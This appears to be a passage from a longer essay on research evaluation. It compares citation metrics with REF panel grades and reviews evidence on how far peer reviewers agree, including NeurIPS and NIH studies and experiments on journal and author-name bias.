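In many subjects, replacing one panel with another would change a department's number of 4* papers by 10 to 15 per cent. In Physics, citations agreed with the real panel about as well as the simulated second panel did, especially under the larger error. The median shift in the 4* share was just over 1 percentage point greater with citations than with a second panel under the small error, and less than 1 point greater under the large one. Citations came fairly close to matching the second panel in Clinical Medicine and Public Health, but not in most other subjects. Traag and Waltman conclude that low agreement is not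 a sound argument against metrics in Physics, Clinical Medicine and Public Health. They explicitly do not recommend replacing the panels, because other arguments against metrics, such as the risk of gaming, remain.

The conclusion about Physics is reasonable given the assumptions, but the noisier one assumes the panels to be, the better citations look by comparison, and almost any indicator would pass if the panel were erratic enough. The simulated panels also make only independent errors, paper by paper. If real panel members favour well-known departments, a second panel would probably favour them too, and the simulation does not model this. The panels in all three subjects could also see citation data. Traag and Waltman reply that if reviewers merely follow the metrics, it is unclear what their reading adds. This is a good argument against paying for such panels, but it does not show that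 the metrics are right.

The medians also don't show what would happen to particular universities. For Physics, the table compares the change under citations with the range covering 95 per cent of the simulated second panels, assuming the smaller error.

| University | Change in 4* papers under citations | Range under a second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | −22% | −14% to +9% |
| Queen Mary | −22% | −33% to +28% |
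| St Andrews | +13% | −30% to +18% |
| Portsmouth | +51% | −55% to +36% |
| Aberystwyth | +255% | about ±100% |

A change of panel might have caused differences as large as Queen Mary's loss and St Andrews's gain. Oxford's loss and the gains of Portsmouth and Aberystwyth are too large for that explanation, though Aberystwyth's percentage is presumably so large because it had very few 4* papers to start with.

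Oxford's loss fits a wider pattern in REF 2021. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Do bibliometrics introduce gender, institutional or interdisciplinary biases into research evaluations?*, compared the panels' provisional grades for 73,612 articles with grades based on citations. In almost all fields, departments that the panels rated highly tended to score lower under citations, though still above other departments. Noise alone would cause some of this loss, because a department that leads on one noisy measure tends to lead by less on another. In the model with 50 papers and no bias, a department 10 points above average on the panel's grades would be 8.8 points above average on citations. Any further loss would have to be systematic. Citations may miss something that strong departments do well, or panels may give strong departments the benefit of the doubt. Thelwall and colleagues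 can attribute the bias to citations only by assuming that the panels' grades are correct.

### How much the answer depends on the method

Even when studies of the same exercise avoid totals, their results disagree. For Physics in REF 2014, Elsevier's analysis found a correlation of about 0.3 between departments' citation and panel averages. Pride and Knoth (2018), in *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis*, found 0.67, while Traag and Waltman found 0.86 and Checchi and colleagues 0.90.

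Part of the variation comes from how citations are averaged. Pride and Knoth matched about 145,000 outputs to 6.95 million citations and compared each department's citations with its average star rating. In Biological Sciences the correlation was 0.19 with mean citations and 0.80 with median citations. Errors cancel in the model, but they cancel poorly in means of raw citation counts, because a few highly cited papers can dominate a mean. Those papers have little effect on a median. Field normalisation and the choice of a top-10-per-cent threshold probably matter too. In mechanical and aerospace engineering, where the panel had no citation data, Pride and Knoth found a correlation of 0.76 using medians, while Traag and Waltman found only 0.39 using the share of papers in the top 10 per cent.

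With a correlation of this size, ranking departments by citations can still give a considerably different order from ranking them by peer review. Chemistry had the highest correlation in Pride and Knoth's study, 0.80. When they used the citations available in 2014 to predict the ranking of the 37 chemistry departments, the average error was 5.5 places.

Traag and Waltman suggest a reason for Elsevier's low figure that is more awkward for advocates of metrics. Elsevier probably used everything the departments published, whereas their own study used only the outputs that universities chose to submit. The big savings from metrics would come from dropping this selection and counting everything. If this explanation is right, high agreement is least certain for the version of the exercise that saves the most money. Harzing did count everything, but used totals, which can't settle the matter.

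Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar correlations. In their review, Traag and Waltman list Taylor among those who considered a correlation of about 0.7 high enough for metrics to replace panels, and Mahdi, D'Este and Neely among those who considered it too low. The simulated second panel was meant to supply a standard for what counts as high, which neither side had.

In *Journal metrics as predictors of Research Excellence Framework 2021 results*, Pölönen, Guns and Engels scored each of 154,826 articles submitted to REF 2021 by its journal. They used two kinds of citation-based quartile and a Finnish classification in which expert panels rate journals from 0 to 3. They then averaged the scores for each university and department, so size has no direct effect on the results. Across 133 universities, the Finnish ratings accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in REF scores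 (a correlation of 0.89). A field-normalised citation metric accounted for 60 per cent, and quartiles based on the journal impact factor accounted for less. All these relationships were considerably weaker for single departments.

These results are what we would expect from averaging, but subject areas are an exception. A subject area contains several thousand articles on average, more than a typical university, yet the correlations across subject areas were low. Pölönen and colleagues observe that scores based on impact factors differ greatly between subjects, while the panels' average grades are fairly similar. In the model, averaging does not help when true differences between groups are small and the group-level bias is large, which fits this pattern.

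The experts' journal ratings did better than citations at every level. In departments where fewer than 20 per cent of articles received 4*, 13 per cent of articles were in journals on the top Finnish level, compared with 47 per cent in departments where at least 60 per cent received 4*. The shares in the top quartile by impact factor differed much less, at 37 and 52 per cent. Finnish and British experts may recognise the same good work, or they may simply think highly of the same journals.

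### Which level is the right one

Traag and Waltman argue that the institution is the right level for the comparison because the REF is meant to judge universities and guide their funding. This argument succeeds for dividing the block grant, and HEFCE's paper-by-paper figures are the wrong test for that purpose. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) also found higher agreement for institutions than for papers in Italian data. Harzing goes further and asks why anyone should assess departments at all when the money goes to universities.

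But Traag and Waltman note that the REF also serves as an incentive for individual researchers and guides universities in spending their own money. Universities that know what the national formula rewards have good reason to apply it to their staff, so a rule that works tolerably for a thousand papers could be used to decide the promotion of someone with four. Pölönen and colleagues warn that national incentives tend to spread to lower levels in this way, and they advise against using journal metrics at low levels of aggregation.

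For hiring and promotion, the argument from purpose counts against metrics. Even if a candidate's papers had as much in common as a department's do in the model, the correlation for four papers would be only 0.15 ÷ 0.325 = 0.46, and a mistake in favour of one candidate doesn't help the person who missed out. Checchi and colleagues are enthusiastic about using algorithms to assess large units, but say that algorithms should be used for individuals with great caution or not at all. Traag and Waltman accept that metrics should generally not replace peer review for a single publication.

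The same holds for funding single projects. Once the results are out, a funder that supports 50 projects could use averages to compare its portfolio with another funder's. But when it chooses the 50, it has to judge each project separately, so the relevant correlation is the one for single pieces of work.

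## How far experts agree with each other

No indicator can predict the random part of a panel's grading, so the experts' consistency limits how well any metric can agree with them. Correlations of 0.25 or 0.38 between citations and panel grades are therefore better compared with that limit than with a perfect 1.

### The ceiling on agreement

Statisticians call the consistency between reviewers' scores reliability. Suppose two reviewers independently score the same papers, and each score is the sum of something both reviewers respond to and a private error. The correlation between their scores then equals the share of the variance that comes from the common part. If the correlation is 0.40, 40 per cent of the variance is common and 60 per cent is private error.

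A perfect measure of the common part would correlate with one reviewer at only √0.40 = 0.63, because that reviewer's private error remains in the comparison. The psychologist Charles Spearman used this relationship to estimate what a correlation would be without the errors. His correction for attenuation is

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

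If a citation indicator correlates with one of these reviewers' scores at 0.35, correcting only for the reviewer's error raises the correlation to 0.35 ÷ 0.63 = 0.55. This higher figure estimates how strongly the indicator correlates with what the reviewers have in common, which need not be quality. The correction assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent of each other and of the indicator. If the same famous journal impresses both reviewers, its influence is counted as part of the common score.

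Adding reviewers raises the ceiling, because their private errors shrink in the average, just as independent errors do across a department's papers. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table shows its results for reviewers with a reliability of 0.3, and the highest correlation a metric could reach with their average.

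| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The returns diminish quickly. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would take 21 reviewers for every paper.

### Manuscripts and grant proposals

Most of the evidence on reviewer agreement comes from pre-publication and grant review, where several people routinely score the same document. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 reliability coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, and the average Cohen's kappa, where studies reported it, was 0.17.

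Even 0.34 may be too high, because larger studies reported lower agreement. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to journals publishing small studies mainly when they find high agreement. When they gave large studies more weight, the average fell to 0.23. However, nine of the 44 non-kappa coefficients were based on correlations between reviewers, which they squared. This lowered the average, although such a correlation is already an estimate of reliability and doesn't need squaring.

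Grant reviewers agree about as poorly. The newest and largest evidence comes from *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), which collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders used an average of three to five reviewers per application, which raised the reliability of the average score to 0.50–0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for "good" reliability, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

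Two American studies found even less agreement. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, far more than usual. The team estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. By the Spearman–Brown formula, either figure implies a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

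In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications in a close imitation of the NIH process, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each of these reviewers was internally consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

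NIH reviewers normally meet and discuss their scores. In mock panels of experienced reviewers, discussion brought members of the same panel closer together, but different panels agreed on the same applications no better than chance. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports these results using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. With only 25 applications the exact values are uncertain, but a panel's consensus is clearly poor evidence that another panel would have reached the same view.

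Some studies report high agreement. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list several reliabilities near 0.2 for single reviewers, but also one of 0.80. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers for a European fellowship programme agreed closely even before they met. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. If almost every proposal is strong, reviewers can give similar scores without being able to tell which is better.

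Hesselberg and colleagues found an example of this among the Norwegian funders. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam agreed most closely, with a spread of 0.54 points around each application's average on a seven-point scale. But the foundation also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because the applications' scores were close to one another. Universities submit mostly their best work to the REF, so a panel's reliability could be modest there too, even if its members are careful and rarely differ by more than one star.

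Studies disagree on whether reviewers are more reliable in some fields than in others. Bornmann and colleagues found no significant difference, though only seven of their coefficients came from the natural sciences and three from economics and law. In Norway, scores diverged most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found the Austrian Science Fund's reviews more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. So we can't simply attribute the large gap between Clinical Medicine and Philosophy in HEFCE's correlations to philosophers being less consistent readers.

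### The NeurIPS experiments

The most direct way to measure a committee's reliability is to have a second committee repeat its work. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did this twice. They sent about a tenth of the submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. In each committee, a paper had at least three reviewers and an area chair, who oversaw the reviews and recommended a decision.

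In 2014, two committees each judged the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers suspected that its reviewing had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found no sign of this. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Kappa is 1 − 0.230 ÷ 0.351 = 0.34, against 0.33 in 2014. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent.

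When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs to look at the other committee's reviews, the chairs described the paper as borderline, with no real disagreement, in 48 per cent of their answers. But in some cases one committee had missed an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had found. The chairs answered for only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, so the 48 per cent figure is rough.

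The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other chose 25, but only 3 were the same. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* shows a similar pattern for grants, where pairs of reviewers agreed on the fundability of 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. Some of this is expected, because chance agreement on membership of a small group is low. But the NeurIPS selection of talks and spotlights was only 8 per cent better than random, compared with 35 per cent for acceptance. Separating 4* from 3* work in the REF is probably more like choosing among accepted papers than rejecting weak ones.

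The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.58 in 2021. If each average rests on three reviews, the Spearman–Brown formula implies a reliability of about 0.3 for one review, close to the figures for journals and the better Norwegian funders. Cortes and Lawrence's estimate is higher. After correcting for each reviewer's general strictness, they estimate that half of the variation in scores was common to all reviewers and half was personal opinion. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but their estimate is for single reviews, and averages of three such reviews should have correlated at 0.75. The discrepancy may have arisen because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which would raise agreement within committees but not between them.

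Cortes and Lawrence then checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores correlated with citations (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. For accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25.

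Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. That conclusion is right if citations are a fair measure of merit, but unreliable scores may explain part of the result. Correcting for this with the reliability of 0.55 for all papers raises the correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers only from 0.05 to 0.07. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, though, so the reliability among them must be lower, and nobody knows by how much.

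### REF panels

REF panels try to make their grading consistent in advance. Sub-panel members score the same sample of outputs and discuss their differences in calibration meetings. Sub-panels also commonly give each output to two readers, who then agree on a grade. The REF does not keep the grades of individual articles for later study. HEFCE and Thelwall and colleagues did get access to article grades, but there was only one grade per output, so the grades can't be used to measure how far the readers had disagreed. No one appears to have published a replication in which a second panel regrades the same outputs.

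The Norwegian data suggest that calibration has limits. Reviewers who were consistently out of line with their colleagues accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general strictness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from the particular application or from how a particular reviewer reacted to it. Calibration meetings may still help if they clarify the criteria. Hesselberg and colleagues consider this approach more promising but expect only small gains from it.

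The ceiling also lets us estimate the minimum reliability of a panel's grades from their correlation with a metric. If two readers each had a reliability of 0.3, their average would have a reliability of 0.46, and no metric could correlate with it above 0.68. HEFCE found a correlation of 0.68 between citations and grades in Clinical Medicine, so if the panel's grades were only that reliable, citation counts would have to be a perfect measure of what the readers agreed on. In Economics, the journal metric SJR correlated with grades at 0.75, which requires the grades to have a reliability of at least 0.75² = 0.56. These calculations are approximate because HEFCE used rank correlations and the REF has only five grades.

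Either these panels were more consistent than typical journal and grant reviewers, or their errors were correlated with the metrics. Both are plausible. Panel members had calibrated their standards and were reading finished work, which could have made them more consistent, but they also knew which journal had published each article and, in Clinical Medicine, how often it had been cited. HEFCE's data fit both explanations. Telling them apart would require a second panel to grade the same articles without knowing the journals or citation counts.

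### Can a metric stand in for a second reviewer?

HEFCE's 41-citation rule agreed with the REF panels at a kappa of about 0.35. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.34, and both exercises selected a little under a quarter of the papers. The papers and tasks were very different, so the match is partly a coincidence, but it illustrates a common argument that metrics are good enough if they agree with reviewers as well as reviewers agree with each other.

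Traag, Malgarini and colleagues (2018), in *Peer review uncertainty at the institutional level*, had two reviews of each article from Italy's VQR. They compared both the metric and the second reviewer with the first reviewer alone. Comparing the metric with the average of the two reviews would have given it an easier target than the second reviewer had, because some of the reviewers' errors would have cancelled. For single articles, journal metrics agreed with the first reviewer about as well as the second reviewer did, or slightly better.

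This weakens one objection to metrics, since a correlation of only 0.3 with a reviewer is not enough reason to reject a metric if another reviewer would do no better. But it doesn't show that metrics are good enough. Suppose that 10 per cent of the variance in reviewers' scores comes from the quality of the paper, 30 per cent from the prestige of the journal, and 60 per cent from each reviewer's own error, all independent of one another. Two reviewers' scores then correlate at 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. A metric that measures only prestige correlates with each reviewer's scores at √0.30 ≈ 0.55. It agrees with a reviewer better than a second reviewer does, although it contains no information about quality.

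Spearman's correction makes this worse, because it raises the metric's correlation to 0.55 ÷ 0.63 = 0.87. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Forscher and colleagues make a similar point about grant reviewers, who agreed most when they rated the investigator, perhaps because they were counting publications and earlier grants, which is reliable but not necessarily valid.

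Even if reviewers agree only because they share a sense of quality, matching one reviewer is a low standard. With a reliability of 0.3, one reviewer's score correlates with the shared judgement at 0.55, and so does a metric that meets that standard. A panel can raise the correlation to 0.83 by averaging five reviewers' scores. Repeating a citation count doesn't improve it, because the answer is the same each time. A funder can combine different indicators, but they often share weaknesses, such as favouring heavily cited specialties.

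If a metric undervalues a type of work, every institution that uses it will make the same mistake. With peer review, a researcher whom one committee misjudges can try another. Cortes and Lawrence argue that, since some decisions will be wrong, it may be better if the errors vary, so that reviewers don't always reject the same kind of paper. Peer review has this advantage only where reviewers don't share a prejudice.

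### Disagreement that isn't error

Many people who study peer review object to treating every difference between reviewers as error, as the discussion so far has done. Bornmann and colleagues cite Bailar, who saw very high agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too similar, and Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement may show that a panel represents a wide range of competent views.

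The objection is mathematically correct. Suppose a proposal's value is the sum of its methodological soundness and its practical usefulness, and the two are unrelated. A statistician judges the soundness perfectly, and a clinician judges the usefulness perfectly. Their scores correlate at 0, so the formulas above give them a reliability of 0, yet the average of their scores measures the proposal's value without error. The ceiling still limits how well a metric can agree with either reviewer, but it can't be used to judge how accurate the two are together.

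Some of the evidence fits this account. In Norway, disagreement among specialist reviewers was about 15 per cent above the average level, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Specialists may see real problems on which informed people differ, or they may have received the more difficult applications. At NeurIPS, area chairs who had seen the other reviews stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent of their answers and said the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. People rarely like to admit a mistake, so this is weak evidence that neither side had made one. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers give different weights to rigour, originality, clarity and significance, and propose collecting separate scores so the organisers can set the weights.

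Other disagreements are plainly errors, such as when a reviewer misses a flaw in a proof. It is also hard to see what legitimate difference in values would lead two reviewers to give different scores for the same number of weaknesses. None of these studies measures how much of the disagreement is error and how much reflects legitimate differences in criteria or values.

Even legitimate disagreement causes a problem when chance decides who reviews what. If one proposal goes to two statisticians and another to two clinicians, the funder is applying different standards to them, even if all four reviewers are competent. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore treat unstable decisions as unacceptable whatever their cause. A funder that wants both kinds of expertise can assign one statistician and one clinician to every proposal. It should then expect the two to disagree, and test whether a second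 such pair would reach the same decision.

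## What experts rely on when they judge

Agreement between experts and metrics is most informative when the experts judge independently, but in most national assessments they can see the journal, the authors and sometimes the citation counts. Members of an Italian assessment panel admitted in a column for CEPR, a network of economists, that the agreement they found depends partly on reviewers knowing where each article was published.

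### Three routes to agreement

Suppose a panel gives a paper 4* and the paper is also highly cited. The simplest explanation is that the panel read the paper and thought it was good, and other researchers cited it because it was good.

The panel may instead have used the metric as a cue. A reader who can't decide between 3* and 4* sees that the paper appeared in a leading journal, or has 200 citations, and chooses 4*. The grade then partly reflects the metric it is later compared with.

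Reputation can make a reviewer's judgment agree with citation metrics even if the reviewer never looks at them. The reviewer recognises the author's name and expects good work, and other researchers cite the paper for the same reason.

All three can operate at once, but each implies a different result when someone changes what the reader sees. If readers use the journal or the citation count as a cue, hiding it should reduce the agreement. If they respond to reputation, swapping the author's name should change the grade. If they respond only to the content, neither change should matter.

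### Holding the journal constant

In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) analysed two sets of biomedical papers from 2005. The first contained 716 papers funded at least partly by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Two assessors had independently scored each paper from 1 to 4. The second set came from Faculty of 1000 (F1000), a service in which invited experts recommend papers. It included 1,328 papers rated by more than one expert, though later experts may have known the earlier ratings.

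The Wellcome assessors gave the same score to 47 per cent of papers, compared with 40 per cent expected by chance, a kappa of only 0.12. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.36 and with the journal's impact factor at 0.48. With the impact factor held constant, the correlation between assessors fell to 0.15. In the F1000 data, the same control lowered it from 0.26 to 0.17.

Holding the impact factor constant means removing the part of each score that it predicts and correlating what is left. If two assessors correlate with each other at r and with the impact factor at j, the result is

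(r − j²) ÷ (1 − j²).

For the Wellcome papers this gives (0.36 − 0.23) ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 0.17, close to the reported 0.15.

Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki conclude that assessors overrate papers in high-ranking journals. But if those journals publish better papers, holding the journal constant removes real differences in quality along with any bias. They therefore used citations as a stand-in for merit, and found that assessors' scores still correlated with the impact factor at 0.35 among papers with equal citations. They consider this test conservative because appearing in a prominent journal itself attracts citations.

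The test is too lenient in another respect, because citations are as imperfect a control here as they were in HEFCE's comparison of men's and women's grades. A model with no journal bias fits Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's figures about as well. In this model, assessors' scores, impact factors and citations each depend only on merit and an independent error. To match the observed correlations, an assessor's score must correlate with merit at √0.36 = 0.60, the impact factor at 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.80, and citations at 0.38 ÷ 0.60 = 0.63. Scores and impact factors would then still correlate at 0.36 with citations held constant, almost exactly the 0.35 they found.

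A correlation of 0.80 between merit and impact factor is plausible, because several people usually take part in a journal's decision, and by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of three such assessors would correlate with merit at 0.79. We would therefore see roughly these data if journals selected papers well, but also if assessors based their scores on where a paper was published.

The evidence that journals affect citations is better. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki cite a study by Larivière and Gingras of 4,532 papers that each appeared in two journals. On average, the two journals' impact factors differed by a factor of 2.4, and the two copies' citation counts by a factor of 1.9. Quality can't explain the difference in citations because the copies were the same paper, but one journal may have had more readers. These journals had an average impact factor below 1, so the effect may differ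 among leading journals.

In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed a far larger dataset of 239,521 ratings by 12,649 judges on H1 Connect, a platform built on the F1000 model. Differences in the judges' general severity accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers for 18 per cent. When Ward and colleagues added journals to the model, the papers' share fell to 10 per cent, but the judges' share fell only to 25 per cent. They take this as a sign that judges did not systematically favour particular journals.

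This is evidence against individual favouritism, such as one judge always rating papers in *Cell* highly, but it doesn't rule out a prejudice that all judges share. If every judge gave papers in *Nature* the same bonus, the model would assign it to the journal, just as it would a real difference in quality.

Ward and colleagues also looked at what judges value, using tags that judges attach to papers, such as "new finding" or "technical advance". Judges differed in how strongly their ratings depended on these features, and those differences accounted for 49.5 per cent of the variance, compared with 7 per cent for papers and journals together. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from stable differences in taste. But each judge chose both the tags and the rating, so some of this variance may reflect how people use the tags.

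### Journal names and REF grades

Selby and Firth (2023), in *Judging a book by its cover*, tested how closely journal names alone could reproduce the REF 2014 results. They had no grades for individual papers, so they estimated the probability that each journal's articles received 4*, choosing the probabilities that best matched the departments' published profiles. The table gives the median share of outputs that would have to change grade for the estimated profiles to match the real ones, and the share of funding that would move between universities.

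| Subject | Outputs to regrade | Funding moved |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 17.9% | 8.7% |
| Mathematical Sciences | 15.5% | 8.9% |
| Physics | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Chemistry | 8.2% | 5.6% |

Selby and Firth derived the journal scores from the same results that they then reproduced, so the fit is an upper limit on what journals could explain. The small errors therefore don't establish that the panels could have skipped reading the papers. In Economics, there were 29 named journals and only 28 departments, so a good fit could easily occur by chance.

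They also found that the strongest departments did better than their journals implied, and the weakest did worse. They take this as evidence that panels pick out the better papers within a journal. That is plausible, but the panels may instead have favoured strong departments, which could also explain the similar pattern that Thelwall and colleagues found. The method probably also exaggerates the pattern, because it puts all the less common journals in one category and so treats their papers alike.

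### Changing the name on the paper

Experiments can separate reputation from quality more directly. The organisers of WSDM 2017, a computer science conference, assigned each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the scores for 500 papers. When reviewers could see the names, the odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 times for one from a top university, and 2.10 times for one from a top company. A paper with a 30 per cent chance without the name would have about a 41 per cent chance with a famous author and 47 per cent with an author from a top company.

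These estimates have two weaknesses. First, reviewers could bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw the names bid for about a fifth fewer papers and favoured top institutions, so the two groups differed in more than whether they saw the names. Second, Tomkins and colleagues controlled for quality using the average score of the two blinded reviewers. Those reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.38, which gives their average a reliability of 0.55, so this control contains a good deal of error. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that, under plausible conditions, such errors can raise the test's false-positive rate above its nominal 5 per cent.

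Showing reviewers the same manuscript under different names avoids both problems. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named only Smith, only Inoua, or nobody. The 313 reviewers in these groups made the following recommendations.

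| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the data supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same text. The name clearly caused the difference, but the size of the effect may not generalise. Huber and colleagues tested only one paper, and Smith, a Nobel laureate, is an extreme case of prominence. Anonymous reviewers were almost evenly divided on the paper, which left a lot of room for the name to matter. The effect on Inoua also depended on who agreed to review. When the invitation named him, the reviewers who accepted were milder, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's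 advantage remained.

Other settings produce smaller effects. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports little sign that authors' location affected how reviewers judged abstracts. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of this research, describes such biases as highly sensitive to context. These experiments show that a name can change a judgement, but they involved manuscripts and abstracts rather than panels grading published work, so they don't measure the size of the effect in the REF.

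Experts can also use citation counts as a cue to quality. In an experiment in *Status drives how we cite* (2020), seeing a paper's citation count and rank lowered researchers' opinion of its quality for roughly the bottom 90 per cent of papers, assuming a linear effect. Many researchers also knew little more than the abstract of papers they had cited. Researchers therefore partly judge the papers they cite by earlier citations, as an assessor might.

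### Inside the panels

In REF 2021, according to *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), the two readers of each output scored it independently before they agreed on a grade and the sub-panel discussed it. How much each expert could read depends on the number of outputs. Physics in REF 2014 had 6,446 outputs and 20 panel members, so with two readers per output each member had

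6,446 × 2 ÷ 20 ≈ 644 outputs.

Pride and Knoth calculate that this meant more than two papers every day for ten months. Panel members normally have other work, so the table also shows how much time each output would get if a member spent 30 days of 7.5 hours reading. The 30 days are an assumption, and doubling them would double the minutes per output.

| REF 2014 panel | Outputs per member | Minutes per output |
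|---|---|---|
| Business and Management | 1,017 | 13 |
| General Engineering | 868 | 16 |
| Clinical Medicine | 765 | 18 |
| Physics | 644 | 21 |

The average load was lower. REF 2021 had 148,977 journal articles and over 1,000 specialists. If they shared the work evenly, each had just under 300 articles, plus books and other outputs. Experienced readers can also gauge the quality of a paper in their own field fairly quickly, and choosing one of five grades takes less time than checking every proof or data table. But 15 or 20 minutes is too little for such checks, so it is hard to see how panels could judge rigour thoroughly for every output.

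In *Rank Hypocrisies* (2015), the sociologist Derek Sayer argues that REF panels' assessments don't deserve to be called peer review, because members have too much work to grade in the time available and often lack specialist knowledge of it. A journal editor can look for a specialist on each manuscript, while a REF panel relies mostly on its own members. Sayer shows that the conditions for careful judgement are poor, but he doesn't measure how many grades are wrong as a result.

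Panels deal with uneven expertise partly by deferring to the member whose field is closest. The sociologist Michèle Lamont documented this in *How Professors Think* (2009), for which she interviewed members of American panels that awarded grants and fellowships in the social sciences and humanities, and observed some of their meetings. The panellists considered deference part of judging fairly because it kept people from imposing their own discipline's standards on another. Deference saves the other members from having to master an unfamiliar subject, but it means a panel of ten may in practice have only one or two independent opinions.

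Gemma Derrick's *The Evaluators' Eye* (2018) examines a harder task, grading the impact case studies in REF 2014. Derrick interviewed assessors on the medical and life science panels before and after they did the grading. Impact was a new criterion, so they had little established practice to follow. She describes how the groups developed shared working rules to reach agreement, and she warns of groupthink. Such rules make grading more consistent, but a different group might have settled on different ones. Interviews are good evidence of how panellists understood their work, but they can't show what grades the same people would have given without the shared rules.

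Another possible shortcut is anchoring, in which a later judgement stays too close to an earlier one. Having two readers score independently protects their first scores from anchoring, but their discussion then starts from those scores. At WSDM, reviewers changed only 73 of about 1,950 scores (4 per cent) during discussion. They may have been anchored to their first impressions, or they may have heard no good reason to change their minds.

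### When a shortcut does harm

The best defence of these shortcuts is that they can carry information about merit. In the model without journal bias, an assessor's grades correlate with merit at 0.60 if the assessor ignores the journal, and at 0.84 if the assessor combines the reading and the journal optimally. A hurried reader might therefore grade more accurately by looking at the journal. But the journal alone correlates with merit at 0.80 in this model, so the reading would add little. Traag and Waltman raised this objection to panels that merely follow the metrics.

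REF panels are not allowed to use journal rank, and Selby and Firth's results are at least consistent with panels judging more than the journal's name. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki doubt that readers can ignore the journal when they know where a paper was published. Discussion is another safeguard, since a member who has noticed a flawed proof can point it out to the rest, but it is less likely to correct an assumption that everyone on the panel shares.

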